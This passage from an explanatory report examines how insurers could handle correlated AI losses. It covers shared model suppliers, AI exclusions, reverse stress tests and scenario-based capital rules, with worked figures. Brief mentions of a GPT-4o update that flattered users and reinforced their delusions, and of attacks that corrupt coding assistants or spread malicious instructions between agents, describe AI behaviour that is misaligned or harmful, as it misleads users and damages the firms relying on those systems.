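Suppose a reinsurer takes half of the business in Gen Re's example, with a 300% cap. It receives $75 million and can owe at most three times that, or $225 million, which is half of the $450 million in claims from the coding assistant and ordinary losses combined. If a widespread event affected all 10,000 firms, total claims would be $1.05 billion. The reinsurer would still pay $225 million, and the insurer would pay the remaining $825 million instead of half the total. The cap makes the reinsurer's loss predictable by leaving the excess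 with the insurer.

### How many customers share a supplier

An insurer mapping its customers' AI suppliers would find the same few companies repeatedly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing on which agents run, so some customers may depend on Google for both models and computing. If Gen Re's 10,000 policyholders resembled the market for models and each used one supplier, at least 2,667 would share the largest one. With the $100,000 sub-limit, the insurer could owe at least $267 million for a failure there. Market share is only a rough guide because nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on each supplier.

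*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this concentration the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price a supplier's mistake that harms many companies at once. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Insurance Business) reports that failures in a shared AI model, unlike storms, may have no clear limits of place and time.

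A failure at one supplier would not necessarily affect all its customers. Trout and colleagues note that suppliers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another supplier. This resembles the Basel exception for firms that can find a replacement in time. Backups help most during an outage and do much less for a firm whose coding assistant has already put a backdoor in its software.

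A map of model suppliers would not show other kinds of accumulation. Security researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every business agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker might also exploit a weakness common to nearly all agents, for example with a malicious instruction that agents pass to one another. Researchers have only demonstrated such attacks so far, and frequent updates limit how long most flaws last.

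A supplier can also change its customers' risks without an outage or an attack. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Retiring a popular model could force thousands of firms to change their systems at once.

Losses can accumulate across firms even when they don't share an AI supplier. An appeal court could make firms liable for a use of AI that is already common, leading to claims against thousands of them. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. AI agents from different companies could also set off failures in one another, much as automated trading programs can cause a sudden market crash. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

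### A shared weakness outside the AI supply chain

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

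*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) linked the findings to a warning from the US National Security Agency, which called on 2 December for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027.

An insurer could not have found this shared weakness by asking customers which AI models they use, because a firm that uses no AI may rely on the same cryptography as thousands of others. In *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside*, the insurance journalist Martin Hinton (2026) reported figures from Black Kite, a company that rates cyber risk. About 21% of the 330,000 companies Black Kite monitors supported a post-quantum method on at least one public system. This may overstate how well prepared they are, since their other systems may not support one. Without knowing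 which algorithms are weak, outsiders cannot tell how many of the other companies are exposed.

If criminals learned to exploit such a weakness, they might be able to attack all 10,000 firms in Gen Re's example, but the maximum loss on the insurer's map of AI suppliers would still be $400 million. A sub-limit for losses from "a shared software supply-chain source" might not apply, since a policyholder could argue that a mathematical weakness is not a software supplier. The insurer could then owe up to $20 billion at full limits. Wording based on the number of affected systems would be safer, because it could cap the loss at $1 billion whatever the cause. Even then, if several criminal groups used the weakness over many months, policyholders could argue that each attack was a separate event.

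### What insurers have done so far

Few insurers have added limits like Gen Re's to their policies specifically for AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover, meaning it came from policies that do not mention AI.

In September 2026 RAND published a study of AI insurance based partly on the policy wordings that insurers file with American regulators. Martin Hinton explains in *RAND Read The Filings* (2026) that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover some of them, but the largest group does neither. RAND inferred the size of that group by elimination. It concluded that such policies leave customers with a chance of being paid and make disputes more likely.

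Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They argue that several kinds of liability insurance already cover AI, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. If they are right about existing policies, customers have more protection than they might fear, but insurers also have more exposure than they have measured.

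Verisk, which supplies standard policy forms to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Insurers can use them to remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and offences such as defamation when generative AI causes them. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for some specialist policies. It applies to the use and development of AI, AI supplied by other companies, employee training and what a company says about its AI. Under a policy with this exclusion, an executive sued by investors for exaggerating the company's AI abilities would have no cover.

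Nobody knows how many insurers use the Verisk exclusions. More than 80% of American property and casualty policies use Verisk's standard forms, but RAND had no data on adoption of the exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed. Approval lets an insurer use a form but does not show how many customers have it in their policies.

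John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* goes further and describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", since many American businesses cannot in practice do what they cannot insure.

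Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes certain AI losses. Munich Re covers models that perform worse than promised, among other failures, while Coalition covers some security failures and fraudulent payments involving deepfakes. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on current standalone policies at $50 million, and they think the largest companies will need ten or a hundred times as much. Insurers that add AI to an existing policy often cap AI losses with a sub-limit. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, working mainly from insurers' public statements. They warn that their count of affirmative cover is an upper bound, because the contracts may cover less than the advertising suggests.

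Demand is easier to measure than sales. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of them wanted cover for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Yet RAND found no standalone AI policy among filings in the admitted market, where states license insurers, though specialist insurers sell such policies outside that market. Trout and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to report how many AI policies they have sold, as American regulators did for cyber insurance.

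### How an insurer could lose more than its cap

Insurers usually apply a limit to each "event", and courts may disagree with them about what counts as one. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one event or two. For AI, insurers and customers might disagree about whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset are one event. Suppose a supplier releases three faulty updates to the coding assistant in Gen Re's example, and a court treats them as three events. If the $100,000 sub-limit applies to each, the insurer could owe $1.2 billion instead of $400 million.

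Three unrelated events in one year could have the same effect. The insurer can prevent this by making the sub-limit an annual total for all widespread events. It would then owe at most $1 billion a year for such events, but customers would have less cover left after the first one. A reinsurer's loss-ratio cap already applies to the total claims under a contract, so it does not depend on how many events a court finds.

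Insurers also need evidence of what caused a loss. Some exclude failures at the companies that supply AI models, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers. But Trout and colleagues point out that without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's faulty set-up. A customer may blame its own set-up to get paid, while the insurer blames the model. If nobody kept logs and the insurer must prove that the exclusion applies, it may have to pay.

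A customer may have several policies with the same insurer. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 firms that use the coding assistant also have professional liability policies from that insurer, with limits of $1 million each and no mention of AI. If their customers sue them over the faulty software, these policies could add $1 billion to the $400 million from the cyber policies. Leung and colleagues note that the same AI loss might count as a cyber incident, a professional error, a crime or an employment claim, depending on how people describe it. The Basel rule avoids part of this problem by requiring a bank to add up its exposures across the whole banking group.

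Even a careful insurer may miss some shared exposures, because its customers may not know what their own suppliers use. Black Kite's research chief told Hinton that many companies' post-quantum encryption probably came from their cloud providers. Those companies might not be able to give an insurer a useful answer about their encryption. If another 2,000 firms in Gen Re's example bought software written with the same coding assistant, the event could cost the insurer $600 million.

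### Who pays for losses above the cap

As with any policy limit, policyholders and the people they harm bear whatever the insurer does not pay. If the 4,000 firms using the coding assistant each lost $2 million, an insurer with a $100,000 sub-limit would pay $400 million. The other $7.6 billion, or $1.9 million per firm, would be uninsured.

Firms that bear more of the loss have a reason to depend less on one model or check its code more carefully. But only the supplier can inspect and correct the model itself, and a supplier whose contracts limit its liability may have too little financial reason to do so.

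Governments may end up paying for the largest losses. The research institute of the reinsurer Swiss Re concluded that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private companies can bear (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). An insurer with a well-designed cap could survive such a disaster and keep paying other claims, but it would not pay for the losses it had excluded.

### Choosing the size of the cap

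Someone still has to choose the number in the policy. The Basel Committee's 25% is a judgement about how much capital a bank can afford to lose at once. Gen Re chose $100,000 to keep the insurer's total claims near the usual 300% cap on reinsurance. Reinsurers chose that cap based on how much they were willing to lose.

An insurer can start with how much it can afford to pay. Suppose the insurer in Gen Re's example has $500 million available for a widespread event after paying ordinary claims. If it relies on its map of suppliers and plans for 4,000 affected customers, the maximum sub-limit is $125,000 per customer. If it plans for an event that affects all 10,000 customers, the maximum is $50,000. The insurer must decide which assumption to use, but it needs no probability to calculate either limit.

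The insurer must also decide whether the extra cover is worth selling. Raising the sub-limit from $50,000 to $125,000 could add as much as $300 million to the cost of a failure of the coding assistant. If all 10,000 customers would pay $300 more a year for it, the insurer would earn another $3 million. It would expect to profit from the change only if it put the annual chance of such a failure below 1%, before counting other widespread events and the cost of holding more capital.

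## What does a reverse stress test reveal?

An exposure limit protects a firm only against losses that somebody thought to limit. A firm can look for others with a reverse stress test, which starts by assuming the firm has failed and works back to what could have caused it. In an ordinary stress test, somebody chooses a bad scenario and calculates what it would cost, so a firm may pass because nobody chose the scenario that would ruin it.

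### Working back from failure

British regulators have required reverse stress tests since December 2010. *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) collects the answers that the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, gave to firms' questions about the method.

A firm begins by deciding what would count as failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that now supervises banks and insurers, defines failure in *Reverse stress testing* (2015). A business plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and it can no longer carry on its business. For example, most of its trading partners may refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders may refuse to provide new capital. Either could happen while the firm still has plenty of money. The FSA noted that an insurer's decline might also begin when a supervisor withdraws its authorisation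 or an auditor gives an adverse opinion.

The firm then works back to events, or combinations of events, that would bring it to that point. The FSA told firms to look three to five years ahead and to consider slow declines as well as sudden shocks, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud. A firm could also fail by taking too little risk and losing to competitors. A scenario counts only if the firm would still fail after doing everything it can currently do to save itself.

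Several scenarios may expose the same weakness. A bank might find that a war, a recession and a cyberattack would each ruin it because the same lender would stop funding it. Replacing some of that funding would help in every case, so the bank would not need to know which disaster was most likely.

Once the firm has identified the weakness, it changes its business or prepares a response. The PRA expects the response to be realistic given the time the firm would have to act. The firm may also use the scenarios in its recovery plan, which sets out how it would restore its finances after a crisis.

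The binding rule, the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), requires banks and investment firms to identify a range of circumstances that would make their business plan unviable and to "assess the likelihood" of those events. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high given the firm's own risk appetite, the firm must act to prevent or reduce it. Senior managers or the board must approve the test at least once a year.

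The PRA (2016) also expects insurers to define business failure and describe the events that could cause it, but its guidance on their reverse stress tests does not mention likelihood.

The FSA wanted firms to use reverse stress tests to find out what could ruin them, including things that more capital would not fix. A bad result does not automatically mean that a firm must hold more capital. The FSA said it would not use the tests to set capital requirements directly, and it did not tie them to the 1-in-200 standard that insurers use for capital.

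### How 110 banks would lose the same share of capital

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 of the euro area's largest banks to each describe a geopolitical crisis that would lower its CET1 ratio by three percentage points. CET1 is the highest-quality part of a bank's Tier 1 capital, and the ratio divides it by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) gives the results.

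A bank with €15 billion of CET1 capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 15%. If the assets stay the same, a €3 billion loss lowers the ratio to 12%. The bank would be damaged but would still have most of its capital, so the exercise started from a serious loss rather than outright failure.

The ECB based the target on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, which included the global financial crisis and the euro area's sovereign debt crisis, the median annual fall among European Union banking sectors that lost capital was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB treated 300 basis points as a minimum, and about a fifth of the banks chose a higher figure. Setting the target didn't require estimating the probability of any scenario, but it did require assuming that past crises are a reasonable guide to how bad the next one could be, and frontier AI has no comparable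 record.

Banks could assume only the government support already approved, because the ECB thought prudent firms should not count on a rescue. They could also assume that central banks would change interest rates.

The banks most often started their scenarios with military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability or cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, or a crisis over Taiwan. In most scenarios the banks lost capital mainly because borrowers failed to repay or interest income fell.

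The ECB also asked which operational problems the crisis might bring. Cyberattacks were the main problem for 57 banks, and 86 listed them; 44 listed the loss of services from outside suppliers. But these problems did not count towards the 300 basis points, so the exercise does not show how much capital a bank would lose if a shared technology supplier failed.

The ECB found weaknesses in how some banks estimated losses from their scenarios. Some scenarios had no clear connection to the lending most vulnerable to a geopolitical crisis. Some banks projected that loan losses would fall when they should have risen, and some expected to keep expanding through a downturn. Several projected losing three percentage points of capital with little effect on their cash and funding, although capital and funding problems usually came together in past crises.

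Some banks needed much larger economic shocks than others to reach the target. A bank that needs an implausibly large shock may be unusually safe, or its models may be too insensitive to show the damage. The ECB was concerned about the second possibility.

### When everyone plans the same escape

The banks also had to explain how they would limit the damage, and many planned to do the same things.

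| Planned response | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital from investors | 22% |

Most of these plans looked reasonable for a single bank, but the ECB warned that they may work less well if many banks carry them out at once. A bank that plans to sell €2 billion of loans at 95% of their value expects to lose €100 million. If dozens of other banks are selling too and the price falls to 80%, it loses €400 million. If half the banks stop taking new business, healthy companies may be unable to renew their loans, which would cause more defaults.

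Some banks assumed they could sell loans at ambitious prices or raise capital in bad markets. British supervisors also try to prevent such optimism. In its guidance for banks, the PRA (2026) accepts a rescue action in a stress test only if the bank could and would take it under the scenario's conditions.

This was probably the most useful finding of the exercise, and no bank could have made it alone, because only the ECB could see all 110 plans. The same comparison can also reveal a shared cause of failure. In 2011 the FSA said it might look across firms' tests for common threats, such as a company that provides an outsourced service to many of them. A regulator could use insurers' tests to find out whether they all see the same AI supplier as a threat.

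The ECB did regard one common type of plan as largely independent of outside conditions. Almost three-quarters of the banks planned to strengthen their computer systems or their recovery from cyberattacks.

### Which AI failures could ruin an insurer?

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 cyber policies like those in Gen Re's example, no reinsurance, and $600 million of capital left after paying ordinary claims. If it fails when that money is gone, 300 customers claiming their full $2 million limit in one event would be enough. With a sub-limit of $100,000 for widespread events, it would take 6,000 customers.

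The insurer could fail much sooner under the PRA's definition. Brokers might stop sending it customers once it had lost $300 million, which is half its capital.

| Average claim from the event | Customers needed to lose $600 million | Customers needed to lose $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (full policy limit) | 300 | 150 |
| $250,000 (average ordinary claim) | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| $100,000 (sub-limit) | 6,000 | 3,000 |

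The insurer can now look for suppliers shared by enough of its customers to ruin it. Without the sub-limit, the threshold is 300 customers, or 3% of the total. The AI coding assistant in Gen Re's example far exceeds this with 4,000 users, as does the largest model supplier, which would serve at least 2,667 of the insurer's customers if they resembled the wider market. Either could ruin the insurer even if the average claim were only $250,000.

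A much smaller supplier could also cause full-limit losses for 300 customers. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube point to the plug-ins and other software that connect AI models to a company's systems. They also expect AI coding tools to spread the same code libraries to many companies, so that a flaw in one library would affect more of them. CyberCube sells cyber risk models to insurers, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

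With the sub-limit, a faulty update to the coding assistant would cost the insurer $400 million. If failure means running out of money, the insurer would survive that loss, so it would look for other ways to lose $600 million. For example, 200 of the same firms might also claim under $1 million professional liability policies, a court might treat a second faulty update as a separate event, or widely used cryptography might turn out to have a weakness.

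If the insurer would fail after losing $300 million, a failure of the coding assistant alone could ruin it. The insurer could prevent this by cutting the sub-limit below $75,000 or by insuring fewer than 3,000 users of the assistant. A combined limit across all of a customer's policies would deal with the professional liability claims. None of these calculations uses the probability that the assistant will fail.

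The insurer may still struggle to count how many of its customers are exposed. As Laux and colleagues explain, a scan from outside can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but it can't easily show what for. A company that drafts emails with Claude would lose much less if Claude failed than one that makes payments with it. Questionnaires help, but the answers quickly go out of date. The reverse stress test narrows the question to whether enough customers could lose enough money to ruin the insurer.

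A reverse stress test should cover government intervention as well as bugs and attacks. Laux and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model three days after release, and that customers did not get it back until 1 July. Whether an insurer would have to pay for such an interruption depends on the wording of its policies.

Some analysts think the search should not concentrate on AI suppliers. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports an argument from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that AI alone does not create the kind of shared point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modellers, though the firm's analysts did expect AI to make cyber events more frequent and severe. An insurer can run a reverse test without settling this dispute, because it can look for anything that 300 customers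 share. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion by industry estimates, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

The ECB's finding about rescue plans applies here. If several insurers cover users of the same coding assistant, they may all try to raise capital and buy more reinsurance in the week after it fails. A signed commitment from an investor to provide $200 million after such a loss is therefore worth more than a plan to find an investor, as long as the investor is not exposed to the same event.

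### Where probability comes back

An insurer can calculate how many claims would ruin it without estimating any probabilities, but many different scenarios could produce that number, so somebody has to choose which ones to study. For ordinary stress tests, regulators often ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", the phrase the Bank of England uses for its tests of insurers. The Bank will include threats from frontier AI in a 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Reverse stress tests usually filter scenarios in a similar way. The FSA told firms to start with many scenarios, discard the implausible ones and submit those most likely to ruin them.

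The FSA let firms rank scenarios by likelihood instead of estimating a probability for each. People can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about the probabilities. One director may put the annual chance of a corrupted coding assistant at 0.01% and another at 10%, yet both may think it more likely than a cryptographic attack on most of the insurer's customers.

Financial modellers have a mathematical version of this ranking. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a dominant approach in which modellers look for the most likely combination of conditions given that an extreme loss has occurred. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) uses a definition that can be written as

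x* = the x that maximises f(x | L(x) > ℓ)

Here x is a combination of conditions, such as interest rates and loan defaults, L(x) is the loss it causes, and ℓ is the modeller's chosen loss threshold. The function f measures how likely each combination is among those that cause a loss above the threshold.

A hypothetical bank would fail if it lost €1.5 billion. It loses €300 million for each standard deviation by which defaults rise and €400 million for each standard deviation by which interest rates fall. A standard deviation measures how much something usually varies. If the two changes are independent and follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the most likely way to lose €1.5 billion is for defaults to rise by 1.8 standard deviations while rates fall by 2.4. This combination is about 13 times as likely as a fall in rates large enough to ruin the bank by itself, and about 3,000 times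 as likely as a sufficiently large rise in defaults. A bank that tested defaults and interest rates separately could miss the most likely way it would fail.

The answer would not change if every ruinous combination were 1,000 times as likely, because the calculation depends only on their relative likelihoods. But the modeller still needs good evidence about how defaults and interest rates behave, and an insurer has no such evidence for the corruption of a widely used AI model. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) proposes a way to extrapolate from data to plausible scenarios more severe than any observed, and the method worked on two models of financial networks. Extrapolation is much less convincing when the extreme event would have a different cause from the milder ones in the data.

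A ranking is also not enough for a firm to decide whether to act. Under the British rule, a bank must decide whether its risk of failure is "unacceptably high", which depends on the probability of failure as well as the order of the scenarios. For each remedy, the bank could compare that probability with the break-even credence.

The ECB (2026) relied less on likelihood, asking each bank for the scenario "most relevant and material" to its own business instead of the most likely one. A bank with many loans to shipping companies could study a blocked strait even if it thought a recession was more likely. Likelihood still mattered somewhat, because the ECB also described the exercise as a search for "plausible" scenarios, so each scenario had to meet a minimum standard of plausibility.

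### Should firms discard implausible scenarios?

A reverse stress test can always produce a scenario in which the firm fails, so implausible scenarios need to be filtered out. If all 10,000 customers claimed their full limits, the insurer would owe $20 billion, and it could protect itself completely only by selling fewer policies or holding vastly more capital. Directors who receive a hundred disaster scenarios, most of them far-fetched, may ignore them all, including the few that deserve attention. Checking plausibility also helps to expose bad models. If a bank can reach the target only with an economic shock far outside the historical record, its supervisor has a reason to examine its calculations.

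People disagree most about plausibility in the cases that matter here. A sceptic about AI risk can remove a scenario before anyone has worked out what it would cost to prevent. A firm that relied on the superforecasters in 2022 and discarded every outcome they put below 10% would have dismissed the score that language models later achieved on MMLU.

Judging scenarios one at a time can also hide a likely failure. Suppose an insurer lists 20 ways the coding assistant could harm thousands of customers at once, and gives each a 0.05% chance per year. If the insurer studies only events with at least a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance, it will discard all 20. But if no two can happen in the same year, the chance that one of them happens is 1%, twice the cut-off. Adding detail to a scenario makes that exact scenario less likely, so this method is especially likely to dismiss a careful list.

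Firms could avoid much of this problem by applying the filter later. They would group scenarios by shared weakness, estimate the cost of fixing each weakness, and only then ask whether the scenarios' combined probability justifies that cost. Even a sceptic could think it worth rewriting a policy so that a customer cannot claim twice for the same AI failure, because the change is cheap. Refusing to insure users of a popular model would be expensive, so it would need a higher probability and more argument.

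An insurer should still exclude some scenarios at the start, based on whether it could act on the results rather than on how likely the scenarios are. It gains nothing from testing its capital against human extinction, however likely that is. Studying an unlikely failure of a coding assistant can be useful, because the insurer can still change its contracts.

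## Can capital be set from scenarios instead of probabilities?

Insurers in the European Union and the United Kingdom must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 year in 200, a standard that Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) describes for British life insurers. An insurer could instead list bad events, estimate what each would cost, and hold enough to pay for the most expensive. It would still have to choose which events to list, but it would not have to estimate how likely they were.

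### Two rules for the same insurer

Under the 1-in-200 rule, an insurer's capital K equals its value at risk:

K = the smallest k for which P(L > k) ≤ 0.5%

Here L is the insurer's total loss over a year. To calculate K, the insurer needs the probabilities of its rarest losses. Hurricane modellers estimate these by simulating thousands of seasons from long weather records. Modellers have no such records for AI failures.

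A scenario capital requirement uses a different formula:

K = max [G(s) − R(s)], taken over all s in S

S is the list of scenarios, G(s) is what the insurer would owe its customers in scenario s, and R(s) is what its reinsurers would pay towards those claims. The insurer's net loss in that scenario is G(s) − R(s).

Suppose an insurer like the one in Gen Re's example has 10,000 cyber policies, no reinsurance, and a sub-limit of $100,000 per customer for each widespread event. It lists three AI scenarios and assumes that every affected customer claims the full $100,000.

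| Scenario | Customers affected | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud failure stops customers' AI agents | 1,800 | $180 million |
| An attacker corrupts a shared coding assistant | 4,000 | $400 million |
| An attacker takes over agents that make payments | 2,500 | $250 million |

The scenario rule requires $400 million. The 1-in-200 rule gives no answer without probabilities. The next table assumes the three scenarios are equally likely, independent, and the only things that can go wrong.

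| Annual chance of each scenario | Capital under the 1-in-200 rule | Capital under the scenario rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | $400 million |
| 0.2% | $180 million | $400 million |
| 1% | $400 million | $400 million |
| 10% | $650 million | $400 million |

At 10%, two scenarios would occur in the same year often enough that the 1-in-200 rule would require more capital than the scenario rule. The scenario rule is therefore not always the more cautious one.

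Holding $400 million in capital costs the insurer much less than $400 million, because it can invest the money safely and still has it if nothing goes wrong. But investors want a higher return than safe investments pay. If the difference is 8% a year, the capital costs $32 million annually, or $3,200 per policy, about a fifth of the $15,000 average premium. An analyst who put the probability of each scenario at 0.1% would consider most of that cost wasted.

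### What a list assumes about probability

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath asked what a sensible rule for setting capital should look like. They proposed four conditions and called any rule that meets them coherent:

- If one portfolio loses at least as much as another whatever happens, it needs at least as much capital.
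- Adding a certain loss of $10 million raises the required capital by $10 million.
- Doubling every position doubles the required capital.
- Two portfolios together never need more capital than the sum of what they need separately.

Value at risk violates the last condition. Suppose two insurers each have an independent 0.4% annual chance of losing $100 million. Under the 1-in-200 rule, neither needs any capital. If they merge, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.8%, so the merged company needs $100 million. An insurer could escape the requirement by splitting in two, which would make its customers no safer.

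Artzner and his co-authors then proved that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, every coherent rule has the form

ρ(L) = max E_P[L], taken over all P in C

where C is a set of probability distributions and E_P[L] is the expected loss under one of them. Apart from measuring losses instead of utility, this is the formula that Gilboa and Schmeidler used for people who cannot settle on one probability. Anyone who adopts a coherent rule has therefore chosen a set of credences, whether or not they think of it that way.

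The scenario rule is coherent, and its set contains one distribution for each scenario on the list, under which that scenario is certain. Adding every mixture of these distributions would not change the capital, because no weighted average of $180 million, $400 million and $250 million can exceed $400 million. Directors can agree on the capital even if one thinks the cloud failure is by far the most likely of the three and another fears only the coding assistant.

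The drawback of that agreement is that the rule treats events as all or nothing. It counts a listed scenario in full, even if almost everyone thinks it very unlikely, and gives no weight to unlisted events that almost everyone expects. Harsanyi's objection to maximin, that it treats the worst outcome as certain, therefore also applies to scenario capital.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of cases, is a compromise that is also coherent. In the earlier example of a $1 billion defect in a shared model, value at risk jumped from zero to $1 billion as the annual chance rose from 0.4% to 1%. Expected shortfall would be $800 million at 0.4% and $1 billion at 1%, so a small disagreement about the chance makes much less difference. However, an analyst who put the chance at 0.01% would calculate only $20 million, so expected shortfall does little to reconcile people who disagree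 by orders of magnitude.

### When scenarios happen together

The insurer sets its capital at the largest loss on the list, which assumes that no two scenarios will hit it before it can rebuild that capital. It would lose $580 million if the cloud failure and the corrupted coding assistant happened in the same year, and $830 million if all three scenarios did.

Choosing between $400 million, $580 million and $830 million requires a view about dependence, which is how much one event raises the chance of another. If each scenario has a 1% annual chance and they are independent, the cloud failure and the corrupted assistant happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But the corrupted assistant might put faulty code into the cloud provider's systems. If a corrupted assistant had a 30% chance of bringing the cloud down, both would happen in the same year about once in 330 years.

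The standard formula in European insurance rules handles this with correlations, numbers that describe how closely losses move together. For three losses with the same correlation r between each pair, it gives

K = √(L₁² + L₂² + L₃² + 2r(L₁L₂ + L₁L₃ + L₂L₃))

| Assumption about the three scenarios | Capital |
|---|---|
| Only one can happen | $400 million |
| Correlation of 0 | $505 million |
| Cloud failure and corrupted assistant can coincide | $580 million |
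| Correlation of 0.25 | $603 million |
| All three can coincide | $830 million |

The formula is exact only for well-behaved distributions such as the normal distribution, which rare AI failures are unlikely to follow. But using the formula requires people to state their assumptions about dependence, which others can then challenge. These assumptions have a large effect on cost. At 8% a year, $830 million of capital costs $66 million, while $400 million costs $32 million.

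An insurer can reduce its reliance on such judgements by making the $100,000 sub-limit an annual total for each customer. If all 1,800 customers hit by the cloud failure also used the coding assistant, the two events together would cost $400 million instead of $580 million. The insurer would then need to know how many customers both scenarios would hit, which it can try to count.

### Scenarios that insurers already cost

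Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, has used "realistic disaster scenarios" for decades. It describes events such as a Florida hurricane or a Californian earthquake in detail, and syndicates estimate their losses before and after reinsurance. Lloyd's can then add up these estimates to see where losses would accumulate across the market. It still sets capital with models built to the 1-in-200 standard and uses the scenarios to check those models.

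The US Treasury runs a much larger exercise for terrorism, which Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe in an essay for AI Frontiers. This "data call" is part of the programme through which the federal government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. The Treasury has completed 11 data calls since they began in 2016, with a new attack scenario every year since at least 2020. Since 2017 insurers have had to take part unless they earn less than $10 million in premiums from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90% of them respond. More than 700 took part in 2017 by one estimate, compared with 57 firms in Lloyd's scenario exercises in 2023.

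In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the explosion. At about the same time, the terrorists use malware to attack a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. Insurers estimate the cost of damaged property, lost business and disability claims, then work out how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the modelled losses totalled more than $240 billion.

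The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, so the data call must cost it less than that, not counting the insurers' own work. An outside statistical organisation gives the Treasury the combined results without the insurers' names. The Treasury can use them to see how large a loss the market might face, but not to set any one insurer's capital.

### Britain's live test of insurers

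In May 2026 the PRA stress-tested general insurers in a three-week simulation, revealing new events as it went along. The Bank of England had planned to invite firms that together wrote more than 80% of the general insurance the PRA regulates, according to its *Update on 2026 DyGIST*. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports the results, which the Bank published on 23 November. The 25 participants, including the Lloyd's market, faced a fall in financial markets, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a severe windstorm in the UK.

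No insurer fell below its required capital. The market fall did the most damage, reducing the sector's capital from 183% to 158% of the requirement. Without rescue measures, however, the combined events would have pushed most participants past their own limits.

Those reassuring figures depended on reinsurance, which reduced insurers' losses from the insured events by about 72%. At that rate, an insurer that owed $1 billion in claims would pay $280 million itself. If reinsurers failed to pay a tenth of their share, its net loss would rise by about a quarter, to $352 million. No reinsurer covered more than 10% of the participants' gross losses from any one event, so the sector had spread its risk well. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same group, and could not be sure how much would be left if several claimed at once. Some also expected help from parent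 companies, and the exercise did not check whether the parents could afford it.

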